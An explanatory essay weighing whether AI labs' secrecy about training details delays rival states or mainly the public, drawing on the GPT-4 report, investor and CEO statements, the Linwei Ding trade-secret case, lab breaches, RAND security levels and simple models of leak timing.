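# Does keeping AI training details secret hold back state adversaries, or only the public?

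## What the argument says and how to test it

The companies that build the most capable AI models used to publish how they made them, but in the last few years they have mostly stopped. One defence of this secrecy is that rival states, especially China, would use the details. Critics answer that a state with a good intelligence service gets the details anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps them from researchers, journalists, legislators and the public.

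Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model's answers improve, which takes very large amounts of data and thousands of specialised chips. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without knowing how it was trained. The training details are the facts about how the developer produced those weights. Some concern method: the architecture (the model's internal layout), the training recipe and the preparation of the data. Others concern scale: the computing power, or compute, used in training, the size of the model, the volume of data and the cost. A rival would most want the algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, because they can be reused in the next model, while stolen weights become outdated.

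A developer can release a model's weights and keep the training details secret. By the usual definition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out, anyone may use, inspect and adapt an open-weight model's weights, but the full training code and data stay private. The leading American developers generally withhold both the weights and the training details of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and sell access over the internet. People arguing publicly about "open" and "closed" AI often don't distinguish weights from training details, and some of the best-known remarks about spies and secrecy are about weights.

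### GPT-4 and the end of publication

The turning point was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023 alongside a model that beat its predecessors on most standard tests. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It also said it had trained the model to predict the next fragment of text in public and licensed documents, then used human feedback to adjust its answers. The company gave no further details about architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

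OpenAI applied this rule even to the research findings in the document. It had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from small models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It did this by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The chart of the result sets GPT-4's compute at 1 and marks the other models as fractions of it, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute OpenAI used.

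Neither of the two reasons mentioned a foreign state. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*, that the main reason was competition, because OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly. He said safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. So the secrecy began as ordinary commercial secrecy, and it may work well enough for that. But unlike a competing start-up, a state adversary has an intelligence service, whether the adversary is a government or a company that the government backs or can draw on.

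### The case that secrecy fails

The bluntest version of the critics' claim came a year later, in a quarrel between two investors. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, defended closed development on the social network X by asking "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied that if AI was the new bomb, its secrets needed armed guards and vetted staff under constant surveillance, and that he saw no such security at OpenAI. He said a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) quotes his assumption that "China is getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code".

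That sentence is an assumption inside a hypothetical. Andreessen introduced the comparison "for discussion" and then called every part of it absurd, and Confino reads the passage as more of a thought exercise than an argument. Andreessen also demanded that the government nationalise OpenAI. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, this was also rhetoric, because Andreessen does not want the state to intervene and meant to show the folly of closed development. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its intellectual property. Neither Andreessen nor Musk produced evidence of a theft.

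Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a July 2024 blog post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024). He wrote that America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and that most technology companies do little to prevent the theft of models that "fit on a thumb drive". If all models were closed, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.

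The argument is that secrecy shuts out the public but not state adversaries. The thumb drive example is about model weights, though, and training details could leak more or less easily than weights do. A single insight can be small enough to remember, but a complete recipe involves many choices and the practical skill to make them.

Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, takes the argument furthest. In a conversation at Columbia Business School, according to the school's account, he dismissed the idea that secrecy could secure American leadership. He said that even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage, and that restricting AI research would only slow innovation at home. The blurb for a podcast episode with him, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), says secrecy "was always a delusion" because the big American labs employ so many Chinese citizens. Those may be the firm's words rather than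 his. The argument is weak, since a person's nationality is no evidence that the person passes on secrets.

All three men had a financial interest in the answer. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI start-ups, which as a group gain from free models and light regulation. Industry analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that an open approach suited Meta because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it owned no cloud-computing service through which to offer its own models cheaply.

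Zuckerberg's position has also shifted. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that by July 2025 he was stressing the need for care over what Meta released. In the summer of 2026 he announced that Meta would resume releasing open weights. In the same manifesto, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* covered, he warned that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. That warning is hard to reconcile with his 2024 argument. If one month matters so much, then delaying China by a few months would matter too, and secrecy is pointless only if theft is almost instant.

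### The case for better locks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes Andreessen's "nightly downloads" passage to support the opposite conclusion. His June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, is about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He distinguishes protecting model weights from protecting algorithmic insights, and thinks the insights are more urgent to protect because a stolen GPT-4 would not help China much without the insights used to build it.

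He estimates that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as extra compute does. They raise efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result needs roughly a third of the compute a year later. American labs that kept their insights secret could end up years ahead, which he thinks might be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold. He expects the gap to widen because the labs have stopped publishing. Before that, the basic idea and many refinements were in the open literature, and anyone with enough money could build a decent model.

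Aschenbrenner thinks labs can keep such secrets, because only dozens of people at a given lab need to know how a given breakthrough really works, and a company can vet and monitor that many. He says quantitative trading firms manage it, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole edge in an hour's conversation. But trading firms mostly have to keep secrets from other trading firms rather than from states, which weakens the comparison. Aschenbrenner concedes as much about model weights. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal an AGI system's weights if that were its first priority, and he concludes that only government help would change this.

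Aschenbrenner's best evidence comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked suitable for slowing neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy eventually kept the result out of print. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Germany, made an error in measuring graphite. He had no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner calls the decisive wrong path. Secrecy held back a state with first-rate physicists by leaving their error uncorrected. But Horowitz's counterexample comes from the same American effort a few years later, when Soviet spies got into the Los Alamos laboratory. The bomb's history supports both sides, which is a reason not to rely on it much.

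Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the diagnosis. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", said that thieves "may be succeeding", and asked the US government to help defend the companies. A month earlier he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or release. But in the same interview he said he would be happy for the Chinese company DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making models more reliable.

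The dispute resumed in July 2026. According to the timeline in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), within five days Nvidia's chief executive rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open weights, Amodei replied, and Zuckerberg made his own case for broad access. In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and asked instead for tighter chip controls, mandatory safety tests and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He mentioned the accusation that Anthropic was trying to protect its business. The company does sell access to closed models, so people on this side of the argument have commercial interests too.

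Amodei also concedes in his reply that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, likewise attributes how close Chinese labs are to their talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. None of these depends on American companies publishing anything.

Both camps start from the premise that American labs leak. One concludes that labs should publish, because the adversary already has the details and secrecy only keeps them from the public. The other concludes that labs should stop the leaks, because the details are valuable. Which conclusion is right also depends on how long the leaks take and whether anyone can stop them without giving up too much. Neither argument supports what Aschenbrenner saw in 2024, when the labs published little and guarded their secrets badly. He used to joke that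 they shared their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones.

### Measuring the delay

Publication is one route by which a rival learns a training detail, and a developer that stays silent closes that route only. Four others remain. The rival can steal the detail, as US prosecutors say a Google engineer did with AI code. It can hire people who know it, distil the developer's model, or discover the same thing independently, for which DeepSeek is the usual example. Whichever route is quickest decides the matter. The added delay is therefore the time that the fastest remaining route takes, minus the time that publication would have taken:

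added delay = min(theft, hiring, distillation, rediscovery) − publication

If a spy delivers before the paper would have appeared, the added delay is zero.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of the four routes takes 12 months on average, that the routes are independent, and that each wait follows an exponential distribution, meaning that delivery is equally likely in any month however long one has already waited. Each route then delivers at a rate of 1/12 per month. The four rates add up to 4/12, or one-third, per month, so the average wait for the first delivery is 3 months. If the developer would otherwise have published at once, staying silent adds an average delay of 3 months. If the developer also makes theft impossible, the remaining three routes deliver at 3/12, or one-quarter, per month, and the average wait rises by one month, to 4 months.

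We can convert these waits into compute using Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a rival m months behind on algorithms needs 10^(m/24) times as much compute for the same result.

| Routes still open | Average wait | Extra compute the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.8 times |
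| 1 | 12 months | 3.2 times |

Closing one route by which secrets leak keeps them safe for little extra time until most of the other routes are closed, so secrecy works best when it is nearly complete. It can't be complete, because guards and background checks can't stop an adversary from rediscovering the methods independently. On these numbers, a secret would last at most 12 months, which would give an advantage about as large as Aschenbrenner's guess for the export controls. His tenfold advantage would require a secret to last two years.

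Different assumptions change these results. Papers seldom appear on the day of the discovery. If the developer would have taken six months to publish, there is an 86 percent chance that the rival learns the details through one of the four routes first, and the expected delay added by secrecy falls to about 12 days. If theft takes an average of one month while the other three routes still average 12, the rival waits about 0.8 months if theft is possible and 4 months if it is blocked, so good security adds more than three months of delay. Taking Andreessen's nightly downloads more literally therefore strengthens the case for security.

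Among other simplifications, the model treats the routes as independent, which real routes are not. A detail that only five people know is hard to steal and also hard to get by hiring someone who knows it, while an obvious detail leaks and also gets rediscovered. In the extreme case where all four waits were always equal, the average wait would be 12 months, and closing one route would not lengthen it.

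Rivals also learn training details in parts. If a recipe consists of ten insights that arrive independently, each after an average of 3 months, the last one arrives after 8.8 months on average, so the whole recipe stays secret much longer than a typical insight. Some routes also depend on others. Stolen code may be of little use until the thief hires an engineer who has worked with it, and distillation takes chips and skilled staff. Researchers use the term "absorptive capacity" for the compute, data, engineers and experience that a recipient needs to use a method. The formula gives the date on which a rival learns something, which may be well before the rival can use it.

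Outside observers, who have no inside access and no means of spying, are in a quite different position. They do not steal, and they cannot match the $100 million that Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese lab offering to a single researcher. Even if they could afford the chips, the other two routes, distillation and rediscovery, would not help them, because both produce a substitute. A rival needs only a technique that works as well as the original, but a substitute would not reveal what a journalist or legislator wants to know, which is what this particular developer did, how much compute it used and whose writing it trained on.

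With all four routes missing, an observer must wait until the developer chooses to disclose the details, someone leaks them to the press or a law compels disclosure. In 2023, OpenAI promised to share further details with selected third parties, who would advise it on weighing secrecy against the scientific value of openness. Fourteen months later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the Foundation Model Transparency Index entry on GPT-4, still gave the company zero for disclosing the size of its training data. The scorers justified the zero by quoting a sentence from OpenAI's technical report.

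## Documented thefts and the difficulty of protecting know-how

Theft is the route people in this debate mention most, but few thefts are publicly documented. The most fully documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The facts are unusually clear because the FBI seized his devices, a jury heard 11 days of evidence and a judge spent months reviewing the verdict.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

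Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he copied material from internal Google documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged and monitored file transfers, but prosecutors said that copying the material into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection.

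Published figures for how much the engineer took vary because some cover all the documents and others cover only those charged as trade secrets. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors charged only 105 of those documents, which make up the roughly two thousand pages cited in the Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

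The documents named in the charges fall into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs itself: the specifications of its components, the design of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that makes them work together. Two more cover the machines and software that Google built around graphics processing units, which it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card, which moves data quickly between computers, and its software. Together they describe how Google joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

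None of the seven categories covers how Google trains a model on that supercomputer. The documents are still somewhat relevant, because hardware was among the details OpenAI declined to disclose about GPT-4. But they are not the algorithmic insights that Aschenbrenner most wants to protect, and the case is weak evidence that anyone has stolen the details of how a frontier model is trained.

Ding was looking for work in China while he was copying Google's files. By early 2022 a recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success, The Wire China reported from the trial. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He spent that winter in China helping Rongshu look for investors, while still on Google's payroll. By the end of May 2023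 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. A Chinese start-up incubator, MiraclePlus, took a seven percent stake. At its Beijing event that November, Ding told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on this scale. In a document from the same month, Zhisuan wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

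### How Google found out

Google had the security expected of a large technology company. It restricted some floors to certain employees, required two-factor logins and limited network access for staff who travelled to China. It also had an alarm for accounts that logged in from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. Ding got a colleague to scan his badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google's investigators discovered this only when they watched security-camera footage at the end of December 2023.

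Google had questioned Ding three weeks earlier. Its security staff noticed when he uploaded another batch of files on 2 December, partly because some contained information about employees and the staff suspected he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. According to The Wire China, the investigator then closed the case.

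Ding had advertised himself on stage at the investor event, which led someone to tip Google off at the end of the month. Evidence of his earlier uploads was already in Google's own logs, but the company didn't search his network history and find it until after the tip, 19 months after the first upload.

The two sides also disagreed about how secret the documents had been. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google limited access to employees whose work required it. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already made part of the content public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the jury evidently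 thought Google had. But measures that satisfy a jury may do little against an intelligence service, which, if the defence's figure is right, could have obtained many of the documents by recruiting one of more than 160,000 people.

### From conviction to partial acquittal

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He faced one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of document. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

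That part of the verdict stood for less than seven months. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors still had to prove Ding's intent at the time he stole.

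The prosecutors' evidence of intent concerned events that came too late, after the thefts on which they had built their case had ended in April 2023. Ding courted state-owned companies that autumn. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. The prosecutors pointed out that Ding had also downloaded the files from his cloud account to his laptop in December, but Chhabria replied that they had never argued to the jury that this download was a theft.

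In June Chhabria refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions or order a new trial, and left the espionage counts for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He reasoned that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government".

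On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Articles from January that describe him as a convicted spy are out of date.

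### What came of the stolen files

There is no public evidence that anyone built anything with the documents. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the charged documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He had them on his own laptop for about a month before the FBI searched his home in January 2024.

The closest thing to a transfer was a video Ding uploaded when MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm, asked for a product demonstration in August 2023. An executive there watched it three days later. Prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining how Google's product worked. A demonstration shows much less than a design document does.

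Expert witnesses for the prosecution testified that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build. They may be right, but nobody is known to have used the files to skip that work.

The US government has since gone further than the court did. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. Officials did not have to convince a jury of this, and because they wrote "or", they did not commit themselves to saying that the company gained anything. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen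 secrets.

Prosecutors have proved that Ding, an employee of a leading AI developer, took thousands of confidential pages and went unnoticed for a year and a half, but not that a state received them. His case shows how quickly an insider can get material out of a company. Because it gives no date by which a rival state had the material, it doesn't establish how much delay secrecy adds.

### The OpenAI and Mercor breaches

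A smaller and less documented break-in exposed information closer to what a rival developer would want. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz revealed the break-in in The New York Times in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it.

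OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the hack about 15 months after the employees did, and only because insiders talked to a reporter.

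No one has shown that a state was involved. OpenAI believed that none was, but it had just failed to keep the intruder out and had not asked the agency best placed to check. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI while the incident was still secret, later wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, while he said the reason was political, so neither is a neutral source. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

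The 2026 breach at Mercor showed that training details could also be exposed through a developer's suppliers. Mercor hires specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade the examples on which AI developers train their models. In March it confirmed a security incident that began with LiteLLM, widely used open-source software into which attackers had inserted malicious code. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that other developers were checking what the attackers might have learned about their training data.

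The tasks a developer orders and the instructions for grading them indicate which abilities it is trying to improve and what it counts as a good answer. This information is part of a training recipe, and it was on a supplier's computers. Suspicion fell on criminal hackers who extort companies or sell what they steal, and it is unclear whether any rival developer or government has obtained or used Mercor's files. If the hackers offered the files for sale, a government could have bought them without doing any hacking itself.

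In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The allegations involve no foreign state, but if they are true, Li took material closer to the secrets of model-building than what Ding stole.

Older cases from the same part of California show that thieves sometimes use the files they steal. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, pleaded guilty to stealing its trade secrets, which he consulted while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski took secrets about Google's self-driving cars, with no state involved, and received 18 months, according to the Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Ding's sentence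 falls between theirs. A year in prison might do little to deter an engineer tempted by a large offer from abroad, particularly if he expects to be out of reach by the time anyone notices.

### Why the public record is misleading

These cases neither support nor refute Andreessen's assumption that China downloads everything nightly, because court records show only the thieves who were careless enough to get caught. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, which is quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding pitched the stolen product at a public event, which a trained intelligence officer would not do. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves behave in similar ways but seldom so blatantly.

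Suppose a careful theft has a 5 percent chance of ever becoming public. If there had been 13 such thefts, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.95^13, or 51 percent. A clean public record is therefore consistent with 13 successful thefts as well as with none.

A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did. Developers have commercial reasons not to tell customers and investors about a breach, and an intelligence agency that learns of a theft may not want to reveal how it found out. Outsiders therefore learn only of thefts that are both detected and disclosed.

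Claims about theft may also be exaggerated. Prosecutors announced Ding's conviction as a blow against theft on behalf of China's government, but the judge later found that they had not proved he acted on that government's behalf. Developers that want federal help with security, or tighter export controls, have a reason to stress how much China is stealing. Amodei's suggestion that thieves may be succeeding was a reasonable guess, but he made it while asking for government help.

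A mid-level employee with no help from any government could get past Google's defences for 19 months, and a lone hacker could read OpenAI's internal discussions. An intelligence service with money and patience could presumably do at least as well. Such a service could almost certainly steal training details, but how often and how quickly this has happened is unknown.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a model

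The most detailed study of how to defend such secrets comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reviewed the literature, consulted experts and identified 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight. They extended a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo and colleagues had found 38 routes to a model's weights. Both studies sort attackers into five levels of capability. Nevo and colleagues described each level by the effort that an attacker could put into a single operation:

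| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

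Ding belongs at level 3 only because he was an insider. China could operate at level 4 or 5, depending on how much it wanted a particular secret. Judging by the budgets, stealing a secret could also cost less than hiring someone who knows it. A routine state operation costs a tenth of the $100 million job offer Aschenbrenner imagined.

The experts rated human sources and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs upwards, because getting someone to talk takes little technical skill. An employee may unintentionally give away a technique in casual conversation, at a conference or over dinner, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that technical controls alone cannot deal with this.

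Model weights are easier to protect than know-how because they are a large file. A developer can keep them on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves the building. If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and data can leave at only one megabit a second, copying the weights would take about 93 days, which gives the security staff a good chance of noticing. A five-page explanation of how to train the next model more cheaply might contain 15,000 characters. It would take about an eighth of a second to send at that speed, and a thief could also remember it.

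Insights are also spread across code on researchers' computers, documents, chat messages like those the OpenAI hacker read, and people's memories. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. According to messages shown at his trial, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person left the job. Whether or not the law recognizes that distinction, a company has no practical way to take back what an employee has learned.

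A lab that guards its insights still needs to guard its models' weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build on protection of the weights, adding further measures for insights. They think the effort can be worthwhile because insights are so valuable. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the rate Aschenbrenner assumes.

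### What strong protection would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match the five levels of attacker with five levels of security. The first two are ordinary good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, programmes to detect disloyal or careless insiders, a segmented network, and checks on suppliers, whose importance the Mercor breach shows. A company at this level has meaningful protection against insiders and organised crime. With these measures, Google might have caught Ding sooner, since his lawyers stressed its muddled labels and nobody had searched his uploads.

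Defence against states begins at the fourth level, where a developer would start to resemble a weapons laboratory. Researchers would work in isolated rooms, shielded to stop outsiders from picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. They would undergo government-standard background checks and accept limits on their travel and on whom they may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all of this without government help. They advise any company that may one day need such protection to start planning now, because buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up.

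The main principle at all the higher levels is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information needed for that person's own work. Simple arithmetic shows why. If n people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives t years is:

(1 − p)^(nt)

A secret must last two years (t) to give Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage in compute. If each person who knows it has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it each year (p), a secret shared by 50 people has a 90 percent chance of lasting that long. The chance falls to 37 percent with 500 people and to less than one in 20,000 with 5,000. Vetting also matters, because if p is one in a hundred, even a group of 50 has only a 37 percent chance of keeping the secret.

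These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real disagreement. Aschenbrenner's figure of dozens of people per breakthrough would put labs in the favourable part of this range. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less hopeful, warning that the most important insights tend to spread easily, so a company may not be able to pick out a few of its most valuable secrets and guard only those. More teams will want a technique the more useful it is.

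When a lab restricts what its researchers can share with each other, they may have to solve problems that another team has already solved, and mistakes can last longer because fewer people are allowed to see them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because guarding insights means restricting everyday conversation. Vetting to government standards would probably also delay or exclude many foreign researchers, on whom American labs depend heavily.

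Preventing theft could set a lab back more than it delays a rival. In the earlier example with four equally fast routes, making theft impossible adds one month to a rival's wait. If doing so slowed the lab's research by 10 percent, the lab would lose 1.2 months of progress in the first year and another 1.2 in the second. It would therefore be worse off against a rival that does good research of its own. But if theft takes only a month, blocking it adds more than three months to the rival's wait, and the same slowdown would take well over two years to cancel that benefit.

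The public would also learn less. Conference talks are among the leaks that worry the experts, so a developer at the higher security levels would have to let its researchers say less in public than they do now. It could still publish some of what outsiders want to know, such as the total compute behind a model or the kinds of text in its training data, while guarding its techniques closely. A rival could rarely learn how to build a better model from those facts.

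### How well the developers are protected now

No leading developer has claimed publicly that it could keep out a determined state. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model at the time, including limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard covered criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted the company specifically. It was also a standard for protecting weights, which are easier to protect than know-how.

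The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to limit which employees could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and introduced fingerprint scans for certain rooms. Several of these measures resemble those at the higher levels of the RAND scheme, but a few strict rules do not make a company secure at that level, because attackers look for whatever it has left unprotected.

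In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Security was only part of the reason, but the delay is still a rare case of a developer giving up time on its most important project to make theft harder. It also implies that Anthropic did not consider its existing protection good enough for the model it was about to train.

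Governments can help with some of this by warning companies when a foreign service has taken an interest in a particular employee or supplier, which companies cannot find out for themselves. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### Whether secrecy invites theft

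Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has pointed out that withholding a model gives rivals more reason to steal it. Rivals can pay to use a model that is on sale, then test and distil it, but theft may be their only way to get at a model the developer keeps to itself. This has become a practical concern because the leading labs now have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

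The earlier calculation assumed that closing one route has no effect on the others. Suppose again that each of the four routes takes 12 months on average. A developer that withholds its model rules out distillation, which should lengthen the rival's average wait from 3 months to 4. But if the rival responds by doubling its effort on theft, and theft then takes half as long, the combined rate returns to 4/12 per month and the wait to 3 months, so the developer has given up its sales without gaining any time.

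The same reasoning applies to training details, since nobody needs to steal a published technique. However, a stronger motive to steal matters only if the rival was not already trying as hard as it could. If China already gives American AI secrets its highest priority, as Andreessen's remark assumes, withholding one more model or method will not make its spies try much harder. Lohn's point applies most to a state that has so far been content to read the papers and buy access to the models.

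## Researchers who change employers or countries

A rival doesn't need to steal training details if it can hire the people who know them. The law lets employees leave with much of what they have learned. The rest legally stays confidential after they leave, contrary to what Ding told his Chinese contact, but this is hard to enforce.

### What a departing researcher may take

Under American law, skill, experience and common knowledge of the field belong to the worker, who may use them for a competitor immediately. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and it remains the employer's even if the worker carries it out in memory. The protection can extend to knowledge of what failed. If a lab spends months discovering that a promising method breaks down at large scale, a former employee may not be free to tell a competitor. But to win that case, the lab would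 have to prove why the competitor did not run an experiment, which is close to impossible.

In many American states, employers avoid this problem with non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a year or so. The employer then only has to prove where the person works. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872. Its courts also reject the argument, accepted in some other states, that an employee who takes a similar enough job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. Chinese law, by contrast, allows paid non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff.

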